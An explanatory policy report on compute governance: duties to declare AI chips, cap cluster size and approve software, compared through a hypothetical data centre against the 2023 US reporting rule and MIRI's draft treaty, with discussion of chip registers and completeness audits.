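# Declaring AI Chips, Capping Cluster Size and Approving Software: How Such Rules Would Work and Be Checked

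## What the three requirements are and why they fall on chips

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. Developers train the most capable AI models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips, and several proposals for controlling that training put duties on the data centres' operators. These include three related duties. First, the operator must declare every AI chip installed. Second, it must keep each cluster, meaning a set of chips connected closely enough to work on one job, within a set size, or at least ensure that any larger cluster is monitored. Third, it must run only software that an outside authority has approved.

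Site A, an invented example, has 512 servers with eight H100s each, or 4,096 chips in total. The H100 is a chip that the American firm NVIDIA designed for AI work. Under a duty to declare, the operator would give the verifier (the party that checks, whether a regulator, a seller or a foreign inspectorate) a list of all 4,096 chips and keep it current as chips arrive, fail and leave. Under a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, such lists would go into a register.

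A limit on cluster size could burden the operator much more. If the limit were 1,024 chips, the operator would have to split the site into four parts and show that the parts cannot train one model together. In the milder version, the site could stay whole if the verifier could monitor what it does. The effect depends heavily on the number chosen. MIRI's draft would require monitoring above 16 H100s, which is two of Site A's 512 servers.

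The software rule would affect routine work, because operators regularly update drivers and firmware, the low-level code that makes a chip run, and would need approval for each version before installing it. They would also need a way to show which software is running. The usual proposal is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of its identity, software and settings.

### Chips, clusters and two units that look alike

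An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the matrix arithmetic that takes up most of an AI model's computing time. A server is a machine that holds a handful of these chips. Interconnects are the links that carry intermediate results between chips, and they are very fast inside a server and slower between servers. Training a large model on many chips requires constant exchange of these results, so the interconnects matter as much as the number of chips.

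The boundary of a cluster is less obvious. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A rule needs a stricter definition than a paper does, because an operator with two halls connected by a cable needs to know whether they count as one cluster or two.

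Two units cause trouble. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a total in FLOP gives the size of a training run. FLOP/s, operations per second, gives the speed of a machine. An H100 can do 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so Site A has a peak of about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing one quantity by the other gives a time:

training time = size of run ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

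If Site A achieves 40 per cent of its peak, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 71 days. A quarter of the site would need about 285 days. A cap on cluster size therefore limits how fast a developer can complete a large run, but a developer willing to wait can still complete one under the cap.

Lawmakers have set thresholds in both units. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI through hardware, compares the two main examples. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, made cloud providers report clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. Site A could cross the EU threshold in ten weeks, but its speed at 16-bit precision is about a twenty-fifth of the US threshold.

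Since sites mix different makes of chip, rules also need a common measure. One is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. Another is total processing performance (TPP), from US export rules, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840.

### Why regulators look to chips

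AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power, but only computing power depends on physical goods. Sastry and colleagues base their argument on this difference. Code, datasets and a trained model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are easy to copy, and one person's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others. A seller can refuse to ship a chip, an official can count it, and its owner can use it in only one place at a time.

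Large collections of chips are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used roughly 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to a figure Ansari reports. At NVIDIA's rating of 700 watts per chip, Site A's chips would use close to 69,000 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting cooling. Advanced chips are also made by few firms. As of 2023, there were fewer than two dozen plants for logic chips finer than 14 nanometres. TSMC of Taiwan dominated the leading edge, where its only competitors were Samsung and Intel. A government that wants a serial number or a security feature in every advanced chip would therefore have to deal with only a few companies.

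This literature often compares AI chips to uranium, which makes chips seem somewhat easier to track than they are. Border posts can detect the radiation from nuclear material, but H100s give off no such signal, so a lorry full of them is hard to tell from any other. Large sites are easy to find when they are operating, but many chips could go unnoticed in storage, in transit or in small groups.

### Computing power as a proxy for danger

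Regulators count chips as a proxy for capability because computing power has correlated with it, though only loosely. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, assumes that capability comes mainly from ever larger pretraining runs (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text), and that recent events have undermined this assumption. Ansari lists ways round a threshold on training. A developer can let a model compute for longer when it answers. The developer can also fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computing that pretraining took, or train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that stays under the threshold.

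In some respects, this weakens the three requirements less than it weakens the thresholds. The unreleased teacher model still needs a large cluster, so a rule about clusters applies whether or not anyone sells the model. Producing longer answers also takes chips. The more serious problem is that algorithms improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), then three years from now Site A's 4,096 chips could do what takes 32,768 today. A cap would have to keep falling just to hold capability constant, and each reduction would bring smaller and more ordinary sites under the rule.

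Some dangerous systems may not need a large cluster. Sastry and colleagues concede this for specialised models, including military ones, but still recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, because the controls can threaten privacy and trade secrets and concentrate power. That seems a fair trade-off, but it means other rules have to deal with the dangers that chip rules don't cover.

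Some researchers would measure the model instead of the chips. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A more basic problem for verification is that the developer computes the loss, whereas outsiders can count chips themselves.

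### How the requirements lean on one another

If Site A's operator declares 448 servers and omits the other 64, the declaration shows 3,584 chips. The site looks compliant with a cap of 3,600, though 4,096 chips may be on one network. The 3,584 declared chips can all send perfect attestations while the other 512 run any software the operator chooses, because a verifier doesn't request attestations from chips it has no record of. Both the cap and the software check therefore depend on completeness, which means that the declaration includes everything it should.

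*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about limits on AI research generally. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues that the standard way to evade nearly any such limit is to do the prohibited work on computing power that nobody effectively monitors. This applies even to rules that don't mention chips, such as a compulsory delay before a company uses a new model internally.

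Even a perfect declaration would give only the number of chips, not how the operator has wired them or what they compute. If firmware enforces the cap by limiting networking, the cap holds only while the operator cannot replace the firmware. The cap therefore depends on the software rule, which in turn depends on the declaration.

### Three settings

The standard of evidence required depends on who is checking whom. A state that regulates firms on its own soil has the easiest task, because it can demand records, enter buildings and prosecute people who lie. Ansari finds that domestic regulation can work largely with tools that exist or nearly exist: cloud providers' billing data, identity checks on customers, and software that recognises AI training by its pattern of power and network use. Such software has reached 95 per cent accuracy with cooperative operators, but nobody has systematically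 tested it against people trying to fool it.

Once chips are sold abroad, the exporter no longer has physical control of them. Export rules therefore depend on the seller being able to tell who uses the chips, notice when they move on through third countries, and stop buyers from combining weaker chips into a powerful system. Ansari points out that the rules alone provide none of these abilities. Location checks may soon help. A chip can answer a coded challenge from servers at known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. One estimate in the survey puts the cost of a network of several dozen such servers at less than a million dollars over several years.

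Rival states checking each other have the hardest task, because inspectors can enter only by consent, no court has authority over the parties, and the operator's own government may be helping to hide the chips.

Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers that roughly match these settings, though a state may stand behind a smuggler. Commercial firms, the lowest tier, mostly attack the logic of a system, by altering firmware where the chip's start-up checks are weak or by disguising one kind of work as another. Known techniques can in principle stop these attacks. Well-funded groups in permissive countries can also mount physical attacks, such as reading secret keys from tiny changes in a chip's power use or jolting its voltage so that a licence check fails. States can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, but this is slow, and doing it to thousands of chips makes little economic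 sense even for a state. A back door added during design or manufacturing is worse because it spreads through a whole production run.

No chip will withstand all of this, and Ansari does not require it to. Ansari's aim for the two lower tiers is to make cheating cost more than complying. For states, the aim is that tampering leaves traces that can be found later, which is the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material.

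The survey's main finding is that several of the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip that count its operations and switches that turn it off, are the least mature. They need between 18 months and four years of development, then about four more years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. Other tools that suit a treaty well are closer to ready. Site inspections and coarse monitoring of power use are possible today, and chip registries are a near-term prospect. These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, so they should carry limited weight. On this evidence, rivals could check each other's declarations years before they could check each other's software.

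Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic rules and widen them later, partly because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if American ones slowed down. But Lifland (2026) also argues, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, domestic rules would give countries some time, but they would still need an agreement between rivals, which is the hardest setting for such rules.

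### Where matters stand in December 2026

None of the regimes that Ansari surveyed in April 2026 imposes any of the three requirements in full. The EU regulates models by the size of their training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The American order of 2023 came nearest because it required reports on large clusters, but the government revoked it in January 2025. All three relied on companies' own figures for computing power without checking them.

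The autumn 2026 plans for slowing, or "pacing", frontier AI contain no chip counts or cluster limits. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models inside the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee. NVIDIA's chief executive signed the accord, but its commitments concern models and the people who supervise them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty.

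Anthropic's chief executive went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model may help build its successors. On pacing, Lifland disagrees with Amodei's preference for blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures, and would rather cap the computing power used for AI research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two voluntary steps by Anthropic: a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run, and an experimental 14-day wait before each new frontier model assists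 with capabilities research.

Amodei's programme addresses chips through export controls, which he wants the United States to maintain while coordinating with China on safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei's essay supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei singles out one step with China for praise, a hotline for reporting incidents, which the two governments can run without telling each other how many chips they own.

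The proposals closest to the three requirements come from outside government. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose regularly what they use their computing power for, with an independent auditor to check, and then to limit research on new capabilities to 15 per cent of the total. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, would wait until automated AI research passed a danger threshold before shifting resources elsewhere. A cap of this kind limits how chips are used, so a company could obey it with a cluster of any size, but it still depends on knowing about all the chips, because a company could use undeclared ones to do research beyond the cap. In the longer web version of their plan,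 Dean and Larsen (2026) would have each company log every hour of chip time, and they think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat.

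## Writing the duty to declare

A US reporting requirement and a draft international agreement show in detail how a government or an international body could make someone report AI hardware. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, created a duty to report large computing clusters, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry it out. Article V of the MIRI draft agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is the international text.

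The Commerce Department wanted to know what AI the US defence industry could draw on, so it looked for the few largest clusters held by Americans. MIRI, by contrast, wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and its draft would place the vast majority of the world's AI chips under monitoring.

### Who makes the declaration

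A site like Site A can involve a landlord who owns the building, a finance company that owns the chips, an operator that runs them and customers who rent them. Unless the rule makes one of these parties responsible for filing, each can assume that another has filed.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) put the duty to declare on any company, individual or organisation that acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster. If a finance company acquired the chips, an operator possessed them and both filed, a regulator adding up the returns would count the same hardware twice.

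The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) covered US citizens, permanent residents, people in the country, and entities organised under American law, including their foreign branches. Steptoe (2024), a law firm, noted that the text doesn't mention subsidiaries, which suggests that it didn't cover them. An American company with a huge data centre in Ireland would have to report it if a branch ran the site, but perhaps not if an Irish subsidiary did. This is odd for a rule about hardware, because a company can change its legal structure without moving any chips.

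Under MIRI's draft, each government finds the clusters on its territory and declares them in a register it submits to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff. Each government would still need a domestic law that makes companies hand over the information. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote regulations for American firms. Domestic law would therefore still have to decide whether a cluster's owner, operator or tenant must report.

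Neither text relies on tenants to count chips. The order dealt with tenants separately. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a very large model. Each report would give the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same details. These reports would show who was using the hardware but not how much of it there was.

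The operator seems the best choice for the main filing because its staff can walk the aisles and count the chips. A tenant may see only virtual machines, and a finance company may never have visited the site. The operator's declaration can list the main tenants and the owner of each batch of chips. Some rentals last an hour, so the duty to name tenants needs a minimum rental size or duration.

### What counts as an AI chip

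MIRI's draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI, and says the term may also include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. The addition is necessary because graphics cards made for games can do the same matrix arithmetic, but it leaves no clear boundary, as Scher and colleagues accept. They rely on computing capacity instead, so chips count if they could be set up to train or run AI and together exceed the threshold. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex that has not yet been written.

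This approach would cover some sites that have never trained an AI model. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a total processing performance of 5,285, about a third of an H100's. An animation studio with 48 of them in one building would be just over MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

It also misses some relevant ones. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision but moves data to and from its memory faster, which makes it useful for running trained models. An operator could keep 107 H20s in a room and remain under the line. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters in AI training but think it matters less than speed.

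No single measure will solve this, but mistakes in the measure are easy to correct if the declaration gives the type and quantity of each chip. The verifier can then recalculate the total whenever the measure changes, which isn't possible if the declaration gives only total computing power, as the American order required. It makes sense to include chip models that might not belong on the list and remove them later, because removing a model takes one decision, while tracing cards after several years of resale may be impossible.

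Sites that house AI chips alongside other computers are a related problem. Suppose Site A shared its building with 2,000 ordinary servers running a bank's accounts. These servers would use power, network capacity and floor space, and an inspector would have to confirm that none contained accelerators. Article V asks governments to "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with other computers, apart from machines that support the chips. Scher and colleagues found a precedent in START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, which forbade keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites.

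Separation would be expensive, because many data centres already mix the two. The notes to the draft's web version, on the If Anyone Builds It website, acknowledge that separation is not strictly necessary and may be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site. A cheaper rule would let the operator keep the bank's servers where they are but require it to declare their number and location, so that inspectors know what every rack is supposed to contain.

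### The threshold, and how Site A measures against it

A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. Site A, at 4 per cent of that threshold, would not have had to be reported.

That percentage depends on details the order did not specify. It counted "integer or floating-point operations" without giving a precision, and an H100's rated speed doubles when it works on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. NVIDIA's published figures double again with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Site A could therefore be at 4, 8 or 16 per cent of the threshold, depending on which speed is counted. The choice would determine whether a site with 30,000 H100s had to report.

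The 2024 proposal settled part of this by excluding sparsity and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the usual industry convention. It still did not specify a precision, so the figure for a chip's speed could vary by a factor of two. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by using TPP, which multiplies speed by bit length. When an H100 switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, its speed doubles but the bit length halves, so its TPP stays the same.

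MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents equals a TPP of 253,440. Site A has a TPP of about 64.9 million, or 256 times as much. MIRI set the threshold this low to make a forbidden training run impractically slow on unmonitored chips while sparing hobbyists. The American threshold, measured in H100s, is about 6,300 times higher than MIRI's. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

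Both texts also need to define which machines count as one cluster. Under the order, the machines had to be in a single data centre and "transitively connected" by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. Transitively means that if server 1 has a fast link to server 2, and server 2 has one to server 3, all three belong to the same cluster even if 1 and 3 have no direct link. The proposal raised the speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre condition.

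One of these changes widens the definition of a cluster, and the other narrows it. Without the condition, two buildings with a fast enough cable between them became one cluster, so an operator could no longer get under the threshold by spreading its chips over a campus. But the higher speed could exclude a very large cluster whose links ran at 200 gigabits per second. The proposal didn't specify whether the figure applies to one link or to all of a server's links together, which matters a lot because servers for AI training often have eight.

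MIRI's draft is clearer and much broader. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Site A's operator could unplug every network cable and would still have to declare all 4,096 chips, because they are in one building.

### Counting every chip

A duty to declare all installed accelerators is stricter than either of these because it has no threshold. Suppose Site A also held 32 spare H100s in boxes, 64 more that belonged to a tenant and ran on their own network, and 200 A100s, the H100's predecessor, in 25 old servers. The full count would be 4,392 chips instead of 4,096.

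A rule about networked clusters would miss many of the extra chips. No network connects the spares, and the tenant's machines form a separate cluster. The rule might also miss the 200 A100s if their links were slow, even though they have the capacity of 63 H100s, nearly four times MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft would cover all three groups, because each is in one place and exceeds that threshold on its own.

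MIRI's draft and a duty to declare everything differ in how they treat chips outside large sites. An operator with 16 H100s in each of ten towns would have to declare all 160 under the stricter duty but none under Article V, provided it didn't network the chips, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues considered making owners register such "loose" chips and every sale of them. They decided against it because they expect few chips to be unaccounted for once every cluster is registered, and because they count on whistleblowers to report new clusters. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales.

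A duty to declare every chip is easier to enforce, because any unlisted serial number an inspector finds is a violation, and nobody needs to measure bandwidth or argue about where a cluster ends. But it also covers laboratories, small firms and people with one powerful workstation, who pose little danger and have reasonable objections to registering with the state. A fair compromise might be to require operators to declare every chip at any site that holds a covered cluster, and to rely on sellers' records for smaller holdings.

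Read literally, the word "installed" could also let an operator leave the 32 boxed spares off the list. A safer rule would require the operator to declare every accelerator on the premises or under its control, whether or not it works.

### What the declaration contains

The American order required operators to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The proposed rule would have required less at first. As Steptoe reads it, the first notice could be fairly general and had no standard form. The operator would email it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, and BIS would reply with questions.

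The topics BIS had to ask about mostly concerned models, including training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and safety test results. The list in the Federal Register doesn't mention the number, type or location of chips, though BIS could have asked about topics not on the list. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as one for both leading AI developers and cloud providers, but few of the required topics would have applied to a cloud provider with no models of its own.

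MIRI's register would contain the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and their interconnects. For Site A, that means 4,096 identifiers and a description of the network. The description is worth the extra work because an inspector cannot tell from a chip count alone whether the site is one cluster or many. The serial numbers let an inspector pick an entry, go to the rack and look for that chip. They also make it harder to declare the same chip at two sites.

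A list this detailed is sensitive because competitors could use it to estimate what a company could train, and an enemy could use it to choose targets. The Commerce Department promised to treat answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the law on which it based the rule. If the list were published, however, outsiders such as researchers and rival companies might notice an omission that officials had missed. A government could publish totals by country or company and share the entries for individual sites only with the verifier.

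### When to declare

The two texts set the following time limits.

| | US proposal of 2024 | MIRI draft, Article V |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | Next quarterly date | Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect |
| Updates | 15 January, April, July and October | At least every 90 days |
| Advance notice | Activities planned for the next six months | 14 days before any transfer of chips |
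| Answers to the verifier's questions | 30 days, then 7 for clarifications | No fixed limit |
| Correction of an incomplete filing | 14 days | No fixed limit |
| End of the duty | After seven quarterly notices of no activity | For each chip, when its destruction is certified |

The updates are about equally frequent, but the American proposal would also have required companies to report their plans. A company that expected to acquire a large cluster in September would have had to report it by 15 April, giving BIS time to ask questions before the machines were running. Article V has no such duty, though another part of the draft partly fills the gap by tracking new chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster.

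An operator could hide a move from quarterly updates by taking chips out the day after one update and bringing them back the day before the next, and both lists would be accurate. MIRI's 14-day notice makes the undeclared move itself a breach. The American proposal had no equivalent, but it needed one less because it tracked clusters of about 100,000 chips, which no operator would move for just a few days.

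The first declaration under a treaty would be the hardest because every government would have to find its existing clusters at once. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could instead declare sites in stages, starting with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, then those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and then smaller ones. Site A would fall into a later stage. This order suits the verifier, whose capacity would grow as the sites became harder to find. But it would give owners of small sites more time to hide their chips, so a staged scheme should at least freeze all transfers from the first day.

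The Commerce Department expected its rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies had to report. MIRI's list would be far longer, but an operator that tracks warranties and repairs will already have most of the information in a database.

### Chips that move, break or wear out

Article V treats a broken, surplus or retired chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Operators may not destroy chips without oversight, and they may not salvage or resell the parts without permission.

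Without these terms, a false report of breakage would be the easiest way to take a chip off the list. If 5 per cent of Site A's chips failed each year (a rate chosen only for illustration), the operator would report about 205 failures. A dishonest operator could report the same number while the chips still worked, and would then have enough to fill twelve sets of 16 elsewhere. Some failed chips can also be repaired, so an honest report of failure may later become untrue.

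The terms on transfers are just as strict. The technical body must approve each transfer of AI chips, within a country or between countries, and inspectors may watch it. For international transfers, the sending and receiving governments agree on the route and on who holds the chips at each stage. In an emergency the operator can move chips first and give notice as soon as practicable.

The transfer rule could delay routine maintenance. Site A's 205 failures come to about four a week, and an operator would normally send many of the failed chips back to the manufacturer. If each return counts as a transfer, it needs 14 days' notice and an approval. The operator could return failed chips in monthly batches, or the technical body could give standing approval to a few repair centres that keep their own registers. The draft also doesn't define a transfer. Moving a server between halls at Site A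 might count, and so might selling chips to a new owner without moving them. A usable text would separate changes of place from changes of owner and require the operator to report both.

Article V has no procedure for lost or stolen chips. Since they cannot be certified as destroyed, they would presumably stay on the register forever. That is a sensible default because the operator would have to explain the missing chips at every inspection, but a drafter should also require operators to report a loss within days.

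### How the American rule ended

The Commerce Department never ran its quarterly reporting scheme. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models, and the quarterly reports would have built on the answers. Comments on the proposal closed in October 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, 2025).

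In September 2025, after the order had been revoked, a list of planned rules reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still showed the proposal at the "final rule stage". One possible reason is that the power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act, so revoking the order did not by itself remove that power. However, the agenda entry does not require anyone to report anything, and it may have remained only because no official had deleted it.

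Other American duties reveal chip numbers indirectly, through exports. Export Compliance Daily describes an interim rule of January 2025 that introduced chip-related reporting for certain higher-risk customers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule went further by limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, providers in those countries could receive more if they met security standards and accepted strict reporting. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but Pillsbury, another law firm, has described it as still codified and legally in effect.

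The EU's nearest equivalent to a declaration is an energy report. The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and other indicators each year. Site A would easily qualify, since NVIDIA rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts and 512 of them would need up to about 5.2 megawatts. But the report doesn't include a count of accelerators, and power use is a poor basis for estimating one. Dividing 5.2 megawatts by the 700 watts of one H100 gives about 7,500 chips, almost twice the real number, because processors, fans and network cards also use power.

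### Registers that start at the factory

The duties described so far begin with the site, but a government could also begin with the chip and record each one when it is made. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and track it from fabrication to destruction. Makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start.

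Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible American registration policy before the 2024 election, concluded that the first step could involve even fewer companies. NVIDIA and AMD held more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could register new chips by working with two or three vendors. Most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. Alphabet and Amazon, for example, both design accelerators for their own data centres. A register based only on sales would miss these in-house chips, which is a good reason to prefer Belfield's longer list.

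Later transfers are much harder to follow. Convergence Analysis found American precedents for making domestic firms report sales of sensitive goods, but none for sales between two foreign companies. To cover those sales, the US government would have to expand its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that didn't comply. Convergence Analysis expected substantial pushback from allies.

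Belfield's second phase, chain of custody, gives companies a reason to cooperate. The registry records who is responsible for each chip at every moment, and if a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder answers for it. A reseller would then want proof that the buyer had received the chips. The buyer also has to confirm each transfer to the registry before responsibility moves, because a dishonest seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips that it had kept.

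An identifier is only useful if it stays with its chip. A serial number on a label or circuit board can be moved to another chip, so a broken chip with a valid label could be passed off as a working one that has left the site. A secret key inside the chip would be much harder to copy, but older chips may lack a suitable one, so a registry would have to accept ordinary serial numbers for them.

Even a perfect factory register would miss chips sold before it began. To find those, governments would still need a declaration from each site, as in MIRI's 120-day inventory. Keeping both records would also let a verifier compare the maker's list with the operator's, which is useful because the two parties have different interests.

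### Precedents from arms control

Governments have often begun arms agreements by listing what they own. Scher and colleagues cite several examples. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers listed their capital ships and the tonnage of each, and promised to notify one another when they replaced one. The treaty also named the ships they had to scrap. START I included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for declared strategic arms. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

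These cases support several of MIRI's choices, including entries for individual items, notice of replacements and supervised destruction. They are weaker evidence that a register of chips would be manageable. START I allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers, while Site A, a medium-sized data centre, has more than twice that many chips. Battleships were also easier to track than chips because they were large, named and crewed. Chemical weapons are a closer match because private industry handles many of the relevant materials, but the count of 97 covers facilities, not their contents.

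A treaty that requires its members to declare all their facilities usually also forbids certain activities anywhere else. Article V does this by banning covered clusters outside declared sites. Without such a ban, a verifier who discovered 500 undeclared H100s would have to show that someone was using them for forbidden training, and the operator could wipe the disks before anyone looked. With the ban, finding the chips is enough to establish a violation. But the ban is fair only if the duty to declare is clear about spares, broken chips and tenants' machines, since otherwise an honest operator could violate it by misreading a definition.

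## Checking that a declaration is complete

Suppose the operator of Site A declares 512 servers with 4,096 chips, but the building holds 520 servers with 4,160 chips. An inspector who picks 50 chips from the list and checks their serial numbers at the racks will find all 50 in place. Even checking all 4,096 entries would not reveal the 64 undeclared chips, because every check starts from a chip the operator listed.

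An audit of this kind starts from the declared list and shows that the chips on it exist, but it cannot reveal chips that were left off. To find those, an inspector can pick locations in the facility, open the equipment there and check whether its chips are on the list. The inspector can also start from records that other people keep, such as a chip maker's sales ledger, and trace where each chip went.

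List-to-floor audits are still worth doing, because a chip missing from a declared site may be running at an undeclared one. But they work only if the inspector identifies the chips themselves, since dummy servers can pass a count of server cases. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over servers allegedly diverted to China. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, they allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits.

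Omitted chips can be in a data centre the verifier knows about or at a site it doesn't. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate problems, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 verification methods, also groups covert projects separately. An inspector can search a known site, but someone has to discover that a hidden one exists before it can be inspected. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the weakest check roughly sets the strength of the whole system. If a verifier opened every rack at the known sites but never looked for hidden ones, an operator could avoid detection by keeping its extra chips at a hidden site.

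### Reconciling the records

The cheapest check needs no visit. The verifier adds up what the operator received and subtracts what left:

chips that should be on site = chips delivered − chips sent away − chips destroyed

Suppose sellers' records show 4,500 H100s delivered to Site A since it opened. The operator sent 300 away, and the verifier certified the destruction of 40. The site should therefore have 4,160, but the declaration lists only 4,096. The missing 64 might be in a back row, in another town, or in a repair depot that recorded them late. The inspector can't tell which from these figures, but can ask about the missing chips before entering the building.

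Matching serial numbers is better than matching totals, because errors in totals can cancel out. If a seller forgot to record a delivery of 64 chips and the operator left 64 other chips off its list, the totals would agree.

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, and from companies that build servers, such as Dell and Lenovo. They expect that even a classified government programme bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. They rate this method very useful to a government looking for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more on its own territory, and only somewhat useful for smaller clusters.

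Reconciling two records can reveal a gap that neither shows alone. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors between 2023 and November 2025, but NVIDIA catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks AI, takes these figures from press reports. The gap of about 50,000 is more than twelve times the size of Site A, but it does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

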